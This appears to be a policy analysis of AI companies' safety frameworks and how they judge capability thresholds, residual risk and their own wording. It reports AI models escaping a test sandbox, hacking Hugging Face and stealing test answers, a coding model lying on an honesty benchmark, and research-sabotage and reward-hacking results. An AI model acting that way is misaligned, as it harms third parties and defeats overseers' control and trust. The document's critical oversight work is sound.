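Safety engineers in other industries try to allow for mistakes they have not yet found, but Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that AI companies do not. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, but the views are their own. They reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, published between December 2023 and March 2025. None of the frameworks specified how much residual risk the company would accept or included a plan to quantify it.

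They contrast this with NASA, which frequently publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would consider stopping. They want AI companies to estimate the chances of having failed to anticipate, detect or contain a dangerous capability, and to include these in the total. For example, Anthropic's February rating would have needed some allowance for the gap involving the contractor platforms, which nobody knew about.

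A more specific objection to OpenAI's standard is that it is compatible with any level of danger. The company could find a risk "sufficiently minimized" at 1 in a million or at 1 in 100 without contradicting its framework. OpenAI has since replaced the version that Collman and colleagues reviewed. The current one requires "robust and effective" safeguards for models at the High level and gives examples of suitable measures, so a company with no real protections could not plausibly claim to comply. But it still sets no limit on the remaining risk, and neither does the Frontier Governance Framework or Anthropic's current policy.

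Collman and colleagues also complained that none of the frameworks provided for estimating probabilities. This is now only partly true. OpenAI says that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Anthropic published figures in its August report for the development and use of new kinds of biological weapons. It estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given threat actor makes an attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon.

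Multiplying these inputs gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Mowshowitz reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such actors would produce. He thinks several of the inputs are too low.

These figures also show how little the word "low" conveys. Anthropic rated the risk from its models in this area "low", with substantial uncertainty. It observes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it thinks a new kind of weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. At the top of Anthropic's range, about 0.2% a year, the expected damage would therefore be at least twice that of the COVID-19 example. Even if AI models accounted for only a hundredth of this, the expected damage would be billions of dollars a year.

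Anthropic's closest reply to the demand for numbers is that AI is changing too quickly for it to specify in detail yet which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be needed. It hopes to make its recommendations more specific over time. On automated research, it says its staff have not agreed on a likelihood. Collman and colleagues anticipated the objection that critics would call any published numbers wrong. They answer that exposing the numbers to criticism is part of the purpose, and that an estimate of a poorly understood risk should have wide uncertainty.

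Anthropic's reply is a fair defence of imprecise estimates, but it does not explain why the company sets no limit. A company can decide how much risk it would tolerate before it can measure the risk accurately. A limit would be hard to apply, though, when estimates vary as widely as those for biological weapons, where the top of the range is 400 times the bottom. If the limit were 1 in 1,000 per decade, the top of the range would be far above it and the bottom well below it. The company would also have to say in advance which end it would compare with the limit. If it chose the upper end, it could not release a model until it had better evidence or stronger safeguards.

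## Judging that a new model is materially more capable

A developer does not have to repeat all of this work for every new model. If a model is only slightly more capable than one the developer has already assessed, the earlier assessment can stand in for a new one, because most of its conclusions about the old model's dangers should still hold. This saves a lot of effort, since a trial with human participants can take months. But any error in the earlier assessment then carries over to the new model. The developer also usually decides whether the two models are similar enough.

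### From "notably" to "significantly"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a preliminary check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if it showed a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks, or if six months of fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model) and other ways of drawing out its abilities had accumulated. If a model met neither condition, the policy stated that "no further testing is necessary", although the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a comprehensive assessment.

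Effective compute expresses a gain in test scores as the extra training compute that would have produced it. If a new model scores as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute, the gain is fourfold, even if it came entirely from better methods. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question. Choosing the weights required judgment, so the measure was less objective than it looks.

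Applying the six-month marker only required checking the date. Anthropic used it because it had no metric for improvements from fine-tuning, but it was also a useful backstop. At the ninefold yearly gain that Anthropic later used to illustrate ordinary progress, a fourfold gain takes between seven and eight months, so the six-month marker would usually have triggered an assessment first.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains no such markers. Anthropic must publish an analysis of a newly released model's risks if it determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. For a model it uses only internally, Anthropic instead asks whether the risks from misalignment or automated research could "significantly exceed" those of the models already analysed. These comparisons determine whether Anthropic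 has to publish an analysis between its regular Risk Reports, whereas the old comparison determined whether it had to test a model thoroughly.

OpenAI relies less on comparisons between models because it evaluates every frontier model it plans to release. It needs comparisons mainly for incremental updates, which its framework covers if they bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version of a model if that version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

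| | Compared with | Measure | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 | Last model to have a comprehensive assessment | Effective compute, or time spent on improvements | Fourfold, or six months |
| Anthropic 3.4, released models | All models whose risks it has publicly analysed | Capability | "Significantly" |
| Anthropic 3.4, internal models | All models whose risks it has publicly analysed | Risk from misalignment or automated research | "Significantly" |
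| OpenAI, incremental updates | The model before the update | Capability | Significant and unexpected |
| Google DeepMind, later versions | The earlier version | New capabilities or performance | Meaningful or material |

Only version 2.2 set in advance all three things the comparison needs: an earlier model, a measure, and the size of gap that counts. Under the other wordings, the company chooses at least the measure and the size of gap when it makes the decision.

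### How small steps add up

The choice of which earlier model to compare a new one with matters most when a company releases models often. Suppose "significant" means a 30% gain, and each release is 20% more capable than the one before. The company has analysed a first model, which has a capability of 100 on some scale.

| Release | Capability | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the last model analysed |
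|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 144 | 20% | 44%: new analysis |
| 3 | 173 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 207 | 20% | 44%: new analysis |

Suppose a company counts a model as significantly more capable if it improves on an earlier model by at least 30%, and each release is 20% more capable than the one before. If the company compares each model with its predecessor, no release ever counts, even though the third is 73% more capable than the model the company analysed and the fourth is more than twice as capable. If the company compares each model with the last one it analysed, the second release already counts, and no model can get 30% ahead without a new analysis. With gains of 5% per release, reaching the threshold would take longer, but the sixth release would count, at 34%.

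Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had the safer baseline, because only a comprehensive assessment could reset it. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to compare a new model with those it has publicly analysed, but that analysis can be in a system card, and Anthropic's cards now routinely cover the relevant risks. For example, Anthropic assessed biological weapons, automated research and misalignment in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If every release has such a card, the last model analysed is always the previous release. A series of releases could then avoid a separate analysis as long as none was materially more capable than the one before it.

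This gap in the wording matters less than it might seem, because each of those cards is itself a public analysis. But each card could rely on the one before it without anyone checking whether the original conclusion still holds. A card can avoid this by comparing the model with something that does not change between releases. Anthropic made such a comparison in September, when it rated the risk from automated research low partly because the new model remained well below its human researchers. It also found that the model's ability to speed up research was "in line with current trends", which is weaker evidence because if every model gains 20%, a new model that gains 20% is in line with the trend.

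OpenAI's thresholds also stay the same as models improve, so a series of small updates should eventually bring a model under its framework, provided OpenAI notices how close the model has come to a threshold.

### When the baseline is a stronger model

In practice, comparing a new model with all those already analysed means comparing it with the strongest, which makes some determinations easy. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat more capable than its direct predecessor on most cybersecurity tests, but concluded that it did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview. More recently, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was not more capable than its most advanced models and did worse than Claude Opus 5.5 on most tests.

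Such findings are good evidence that a model has no unfamiliar abilities, but weaker evidence that its release adds no risk, because models with the same abilities can have different safeguards. For example, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser restrictions, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Although neither is more capable, an analysis of one would not be enough to determine the risk from the other.

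The baseline can be a model the public has never used. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report publicly analysed Model 2, an internal model more capable than Mythos 5. If a later public model were far stronger than anything previously released but only as strong as Model 2, Anthropic could find that it was not significantly more capable than the strongest model already analysed.

The policy also lists the risks an earlier analysis might cover as weapons production, misalignment "or" automated research. Under a literal reading, an analysis of any one of these is enough to make a model part of the baseline. Anthropic could then compare a public model whose main danger was help with biological weapons with an internal model it had examined only for misalignment. A more sensible reading would match each risk with an earlier analysis of the same risk, but the policy does not require this.

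### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic applied the version 2.2 markers when it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the model as an incremental improvement on Claude Opus 4, released that May, and concludes that it met neither marker. The policy therefore did not require new evaluations.

Anyone could check the six-month marker against the release dates, which were less than three months apart. For effective compute, Anthropic's statement of compliance gave no figure, so readers had to trust the company's conclusion that the gain was less than fourfold.

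One customer's results suggested a larger step. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that Windsurf, a coding software company, had found Opus 4.1 one standard deviation better than Opus 4 on its test of junior developers' work. Windsurf considered this gain about as large as the one from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4, which was a change of model generation.

This does not show that Anthropic was wrong, because nobody can convert a standard deviation on one company's coding test into effective compute, and progress in coding does not necessarily bring progress in biology. But coding was one of the fields Anthropic meant to include in its measure, so publishing the number would have helped.

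A mistake would probably have had little effect in this case. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 under the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4, so a full assessment could have changed its safeguards only by showing that it needed stronger ones. Anthropic also voluntarily ran automated tests, but these were not a comprehensive assessment, so Opus 4 remained the baseline for later models. Under version 3.4, a similar addendum could become the new baseline if it analysed the relevant risks.

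Anthropic also checked whether the new model behaved differently, which a comparison of capabilities would not reveal. In simulated conversations, Opus 4.1 cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4, but it did slightly worse on some tests of reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to complete a task without really solving it). These changes could affect risk even if the model's abilities stayed the same. A template framework from METR (2025) has a separate step for "similarly safe or safer models", which better describes what a company needs to know before it reuses an old assessment.

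### Model 2 and the choice of measure

Anthropic had more data on Model 2, but how far ahead it appeared depended on the measure. According to Mowshowitz, the August Risk Report called it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and a noticeable improvement for internal work. Anthropic added that the jump was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

The jump to Mythos Preview is a very large one to use for comparison. In April, Anthropic described the model as showing a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks, and Mowshowitz thinks the leap equaled several ordinary releases. A much smaller step could still be significant. Mowshowitz took the choice of comparison as a hint that, for internal purposes, Model 2 was several releases ahead.

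*国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives more detail on the two measures Mowshowitz compared. Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 on the capabilities index was about 1.5 points, with a wide margin of error, and was smaller than the gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. The researcher-substitution test, called CoBench, consists of 449 real research and development problems from Anthropic. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on it, Mythos Preview 54.8%, and Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic estimates that a system able to fully replace its technical staff would score at least 85%.

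Of the two older models, Mythos 5 is ahead on the index but behind on CoBench. On 449 problems, that 4.5-point gap could well be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5.

Even on CoBench alone, the size of the gap depends on which model Anthropic uses for comparison and how it expresses the result.

| Model 2's lead on CoBench | Over Mythos 5 | Over Mythos Preview |
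|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| Increase relative to the older model's score | 25% | 15% |
| Share of the older model's distance to 85% that Model 2 covered | 36% | 26% |

All four percentages in the last two rows are reasonable ways to describe the same test results, but only one would qualify if "significant" meant 30%. The distance to 85% seems most relevant to automated research, because it measures how much closer the company has come to replacing its staff, but it would be a poor guide to the risk from biological weapons.

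The policy's test for an internal model is risk, which depends on how the company uses the model as well as on how capable it is. Anthropic was using Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation. A small gain in ability could matter more in a model with that much access than a large gain in one that few people use. The policy also allows Anthropic to include models in the Risk Report voluntarily, so Model 2's inclusion does not establish that Anthropic judged the risk significantly higher.

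### The difficulty of fixing a number

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives an outsider's account of successive releases, in which each model is moderately more capable than the last, the scores rise, and Anthropic decides whether the gain is enough to cross a threshold. He thinks most of these decisions have been good, and he agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the second threshold for biological weapons. But he wants to know what higher score would have changed that conclusion, and he doubts that the method would catch a sudden change in advance.

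The biology results for Mythos 5.2 show why it would be hard to choose a single number. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what teams produced with it, 79% more than the 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made pervasive errors of judgment. Mowshowitz called the overall improvement modest. The improvement would have looked large under a rule based on time saved, but might have looked close to zero under one based on feasibility.

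A numerical threshold is also useful only while the test can still measure progress. 吕 reports that Anthropic's most concrete task-based evaluations were saturated by August. A company that defined "significantly" by such a test would find each new model about as capable as the last, however much it had improved. Saturation is a good reason not to rely on one fixed score, but it does not affect a calendar marker.

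Each Anthropic Risk Report must cover all of the company's public models, including those it doesn't consider significantly more capable. A new public model whose capabilities Anthropic underestimates should therefore still appear in a Risk Report within about seven months. The reports must also cover internal models that Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research. They must cover other internal models only if Anthropic judges them significantly more capable, so one mistake could keep such a model out of both the separate analysis and the next Risk Report.

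## When the company interprets its own criteria

To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company has to establish what the model can do and what the threshold's wording means. Logs and further tests can show which flaws a model used to break into a server, but they cannot settle whether the server was a "hardened" target, because people who agree on every detail of the attack may still define "hardened" differently.

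Outsiders can dispute a developer's interpretation of its framework more easily than its test results. The developer has the unreleased model and the data, but anyone can read the published framework, and the developer's only special knowledge of it is what it meant to write. The developer still has the authority to decide what the framework means. Anthropic's policy gives "judgment calls on policy interpretation" to its Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision on which models the Preparedness Framework covers. OpenAI names nobody to settle what the framework's other terms mean, but in practice the same group and the company's leadership do so.

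### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, it treated the model as High capability in cybersecurity as a precaution. The measures OpenAI lists for that level include requiring "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model that acts against its developer's intentions, whereas misuse safeguards stop harmful users.

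The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation five days after the release. The accusation was serious because a California law had required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

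OpenAI had already defended itself in the model's system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was "ambiguous" and could seem to require safeguards for every internal deployment of a model at the High level in cybersecurity. It said its "intended meaning" was that safeguards are necessary only when this capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, by which OpenAI means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

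The phrase "in conjunction with" comes from the framework's column on risks, where OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities could get past sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running code) and monitoring, which would weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. The column on safeguards in the same table contains no such condition. The best argument for OpenAI's reading is that a safeguard is unnecessary if the risk it addresses is absent.

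Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, had read the same documents and replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI was blaming the wording when it should have admitted that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the wording clear. Of the four, only Gallagher writes for the Midas Project.

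Appendix C.2 of the framework supports the critics. OpenAI lists claims there that a developer can use to show that its protections against misalignment are good enough. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, and the suggested evidence is long-range autonomy evaluations. If the clause covered only models that already had long-range autonomy, this way of satisfying it would be useless in cybersecurity. The argument isn't conclusive, because OpenAI wrote the appendix for other risks too.

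Another table in the framework is harder to interpret. In the row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI says it will require a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capability in any tracked area. This could apply only to models with long-range autonomy, since that is the subject of the row. It could also be a temporary rule for every High model until OpenAI can measure autonomy properly. In the next sentence, OpenAI says it will decide how autonomy should affect its governance "as this category matures", which fits the temporary rule better.

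The choice of reading also determined what OpenAI had to prove. If the clause covered every High model, OpenAI could still have gone ahead with a model that lacked autonomy, but it would have had to show in a Safeguards Report that the model lacked it. If the clause covered only autonomous models, OpenAI could skip the report as long as it did not find autonomy. In the same system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of work on a computer's command line. So even if the model lacked long-range autonomy, OpenAI might have been unable to prove it, as the stricter reading required.

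A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in these proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The evidence was mixed. The model failed Irregular's multi-stage attacks, which supports OpenAI's claim. But OpenAI itself wrote that the model's results in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

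Apollo Research also found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than its predecessors, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. The tasks were short, so they did not measure long-range autonomy. But Apollo warned that such gains could weaken any safety argument that depends mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI relied on such an argument about autonomy.

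In the same document, OpenAI handled doubt about the two abilities in opposite ways. It applied safeguards for cybersecurity while still unsure about the ability. For long-range autonomy, it wrote that it did not "yet have evidence" of the ability and acted as though the ability were absent.

The table shows how the interpretation and the facts combine, on the assumption that OpenAI's other protections fell short of the High standard. OpenAI nearly conceded this when it wrote that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

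| Which models does the clause cover? | If GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Every model at the High level in cybersecurity | Broken | Broken, unless OpenAI could show the absence in a Safeguards Report |
| Only those that also have long-range autonomy | Broken | Kept |

OpenAI therefore had to be right about both the meaning of the clause and the model's abilities, while its critics had to be right about only one. The critics have the better case on the meaning, because people outside the company could rely only on what it had published, and the published requirement had no condition about autonomy. OpenAI may be sincere about what it intended, and the column on risks partly supports its account.

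The timing also counts against OpenAI. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. OpenAI instead announced its interpretation in the system card for the first model affected, which made it hard for outsiders to tell whether it was clarifying the rule or making an exception. OpenAI promised to make the meaning explicit in a future version of the framework, but it was still using the same version when it assessed GPT-6 Astra seven months later.

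Even if OpenAI had accepted the stricter reading, it would still have had to decide what counted as a "High standard" of protection. The examples in the appendix are explicitly not a checklist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from when the framework was new, welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment but criticized its sections on safeguards for setting no level of assurance.

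### The Hugging Face breach and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, two OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released at the High level, and the other was a more capable, unreleased system.

Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that several safety experts thought the models might have reached the Critical level, which would have triggered OpenAI's promised halt in development. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that "a plain reading" would put the models at that level. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold, but promised to publish a technical report after a review.

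A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The table compares each part of the definition with what Nolan reported and with two later accounts: Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which covers the technical report, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

| Condition | Wording | Reported events | Met? |
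|---|---|---|---|
| Finding exploits | "functional zero-day exploits" | The models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet | Yes |
| | "of all severity levels" | Johnston questioned whether the flaws were severe enough | Disputable |
| | "many" systems | The models reached OpenAI's research infrastructure, Hugging Face, a Modal Labs customer and an account at another service | Disputable |
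| | "hardened real-world critical systems" | The targets included a locked-down test environment and an AI company's systems | Disputable |
| | "without human intervention" | Nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face | Probably |
| Running attacks | "end-to-end novel strategies" | The models escaped, chose an outside target and stole the answers to their test | Probably |
| | "hardened targets" | The targets were the same | Disputable |
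| | "only a high level desired goal" | The models had a test to solve and found their own route | Probably |

"All severity levels" is the strangest phrase in the definition. Johnston suggested that a model might have to show that it could exploit a more severe class of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. That would be sensible, but the literal wording would absurdly exclude a model that could exploit only the most severe flaws.

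"Many" is vague. Four separate environments might be enough, but access to four environments does not show that an intruder used four zero-day exploits, because they could also get in with stolen passwords or through a known flaw.

The case for a Critical finding is stronger under the condition about running attacks, because that condition contains neither phrase. OpenAI gives attacks that use new zero-days as an example of novel operations, which makes the "novel" requirement easier to meet than it looks. The main uncertainty is over "hardened", which OpenAI does not define. The word is especially hard to apply after a successful attack, because the breach can mean either that the models defeated strong defences or that the defences were weaker than OpenAI thought.

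Some evidence suggests the defences were weak. After the breach, OpenAI removed "potentially vulnerable shared services" from its research environment and added controls so that a single compromised component would not give a model access to the internet. But if a company can call every target insufficiently hardened after a model defeats it, no attack will ever meet the condition.

In February, OpenAI used the column on risks to interpret its safeguards clause. The same method gives no clear answer about the Critical level. The column lists OpenAI's own infrastructure among the systems whose compromise could lead to catastrophe, and the models did compromise part of that infrastructure. But the same sentence is about a model that can attack "all software", which is far more than anyone reported in July.

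OpenAI had published some clearer guidance in May, in its Frontier Governance Framework, which repeats the Critical definition as the top tier of cyber risk and adds examples, including "self-directed campaign orchestration" and "sustained end-to-end operations without human intervention". These closely fit the July breach, but they are only examples, and OpenAI still makes the final judgment.

### What OpenAI decided about the Critical level

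OpenAI had ruled out the Critical level for GPT-5.6 Sol less than two weeks before it disclosed the breach. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, gave the reason that the model could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in testing. OpenAI added that Sol had found flaws and the building blocks of attacks in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but had not combined them into a complete working exploit "under the conditions tested". It cautioned that benchmarks could not capture every way of using a model.

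Independent tests by Irregular broadly supported the High rating. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol found and exploited serious zero-days in several real systems, including mobile operating systems and databases. Sol also solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios in the test that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed. But it still showed "clear limitations against hardened targets", so the support for the High rating depends on what counts as "hardened".

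OpenAI also had evidence from outside its formal tests. Axios reported that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and breaking out of their test environments, and that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, before the system card came out. Some of these signs may have concerned the unreleased model. But a company can apply a definition carefully and still get the wrong answer if it overlooks some of the facts.

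On 7 August, OpenAI restated that it had assessed its previous models, including Sol, at the High level "rather than Critical". It did not explain which part of the Critical definition the breach had failed to meet, and it did not name the unreleased model. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and called it "the first model we are designating at this level", so it had not designated either of the models behind the breach as Critical.

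OpenAI's reasons for the two ratings suggest how it applies the definition. Sol did not produce a complete exploit against a browser, while Astra did and also took full control of a hardened operating system, which answers Johnston's question about the severity of the flaws. OpenAI seems to treat a complete attack on a heavily defended browser or operating system as the decisive evidence. This test is reasonable and would be much easier for outsiders to check than "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI has not written it into the framework. The test also barely covers the condition on running attacks, which was the one the breach came closest to meeting.

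OpenAI interpreted "many" fairly generously in its finding about Astra, since the expert assessments it described covered one browser and one operating system. It also summarized the threshold more loosely than the framework defines it, writing that a model at this level can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, gave reporters almost the same description, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The summary omits "all severity levels" and "critical", and "without a person guiding each step" allows for occasional human intervention. The July models come closer to meeting this summary than the framework's definition.

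In November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for approved security teams. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model built working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for Sol using the same software. The model also found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity. The large gap in Linux exploits makes it easier to accept that Astra and Sol belong at different levels, but it does not show where the boundary lies or on which side of it the unreleased model in the July breach belonged.

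A Critical finding in July might not have changed much, because OpenAI paused some of its training after the breach anyway. The promised halt also lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical standard". The framework's appendix sets out only the High standard, so OpenAI would have had to write the standard for ending its own pause. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It could have defined "many" and "hardened" in that update, but Astra reached the level first.

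The breach also reopened the dispute from February. Johnston told Nolan that a model that had hacked another company over several days "clearly has long-range autonomy", and asked where the safeguards were. If he was right and OpenAI was using Sol internally on a large scale, the model needed safeguards against misalignment even under OpenAI's interpretation of its clause.

The phrase "large-scale internal deployment" could be disputed next, because the breach happened during a test and OpenAI could argue that a test is not a deployment. OpenAI disclosed in August that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the most advanced training runs, and had not covered all work in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for every evaluation with tools that involves a model at least as capable as Sol. The new requirement protects against a similar breach but does not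 settle whether the old clause already required such monitoring.

### Limits that depend on which models they cover

A numerical limit avoids arguments about words such as "many", but the company still has to decide which models the limit covers. Gallagher describes a limit that xAI included in its framework in August 2025, which barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

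The score was almost 22 points above the limit, so the decision depended entirely on whether the rule covered a coding model. xAI's position was reasonable if its concern was that people would believe false answers from a general chatbot, because programmers mostly use a coding model for other things. But Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that take actions. A coding agent also reports on its own work, and if it wrongly says that a test passed, the user may install faulty software.

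If xAI had exempted coding models when it set the limit, readers would have known the promise was narrower. An exemption that a company announces only after a model has failed is much less credible, even if the reasons are good, because the company could find a similar reason for almost any model it wanted to release.

xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just within the limit. A result that close says little about which side of the line the model is really on. On a test with 1,000 independent questions, for example, a model that lies 51% of the time would score 49% or less about once in ten attempts. A company that wanted to be confident of meeting the limit would need a margin below it, or a much longer test.

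Google faced a similar question about scope in February 2026, when it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published the new assessment that its framework calls for after a material increase in performance. A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that the company had done further safety tests.

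A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had probably been running on this model all along, which would make Google's first answer factually wrong. Even if that answer was correct, it did not address the framework's test. A score that more than doubled was a material increase in performance by any ordinary reading, whether Google called the product a mode or a model.

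## The argument that judgment makes commitments unfalsifiable

Critics could challenge xAI and Google by comparing a published test score with a published rule. If a commitment depends only on what the company concludes, critics may have nothing to compare. Some critics argue that such a commitment is unfalsifiable because nobody could show that the company had broken it.

A promise is unfalsifiable if no observation could show that its maker had broken it. The philosopher Karl Popper used the word slightly differently, for theories. He called a theory falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation, as "all swans are white" rules out a black swan. Judgment-based promises are falsifiable in Popper's sense. A company that promises not to deploy a model if it judges the risk unacceptable has ruled out making that judgment and deploying anyway. But outsiders usually cannot see such a breach,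 because it would happen inside the company. Better access could therefore fix the problem with the promise, though it would not help with a theory that ruled nothing out.

### The argument and who makes it

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The condition of the commitment is the company's own conclusion.
2. Outsiders cannot observe that conclusion, apart from what the company says about it.
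3. Any deployment is consistent with some favourable conclusion.
4. Therefore, no outsider can show that a deployment broke the commitment.

Suppose a company makes the promise above and releases a model, and criminals use the model to shut down a power grid. Critics accuse the company of breaking its promise. The company replies that it had judged the risk acceptable, and that acceptable risk does not mean no risk. If the argument is right, the critics could never refute that reply.

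Zvi Mowshowitz makes this argument most plainly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his reading of the policy's February 2026 rewrite. Anthropic asks developers to make a good argument that their models are safe, but Mowshowitz writes of the company, "They decide what is a good argument." He thinks a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough. Under the old AI Safety Levels, Anthropic would have had to keep its commitments even if doing so proved expensive, or at least admit that it had not.

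Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes. This is a separate problem from unfalsifiability, since outsiders can see when a company rewrites its policy. Because both versions were public, he could say that the February rewrite broke promises people had relied on.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to determine whether it has kept its word. Their wider survey scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. They calculated that a company adopting the best practice of its peers on every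 criterion would score 51%, so the state of the science does not explain all of the vagueness.

The industry accepts much of the first premise. The Frontier Model Forum, which several large US developers formed in 2023, compared biological thresholds and found that all refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) concedes that "significant" is ambiguous, so developers "must still exercise judgment" about how much help is acceptable.

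A framework can also be unfalsifiable because it promises nothing. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, noticed that Google DeepMind's first framework often used the word "aim" and never the word "commit". He thought the framework was too imprecise for the company to commit to even if it wanted to. A DeepMind employee replied that the company preferred to try the framework out first, and that its leaders thought carefully about which commitments to make because they took commitments seriously. That is a fair reason to promise little at first, but outsiders have nothing to check in the meantime.

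### The finding that OpenAI's framework guarantees nothing

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, using affordance theory, which studies what an object lets people do with it. A football, for example, lets people play a game but does not require them to. In their version of the theory, an object can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or merely allow an action. People can work around all of these except a demand or a refusal.

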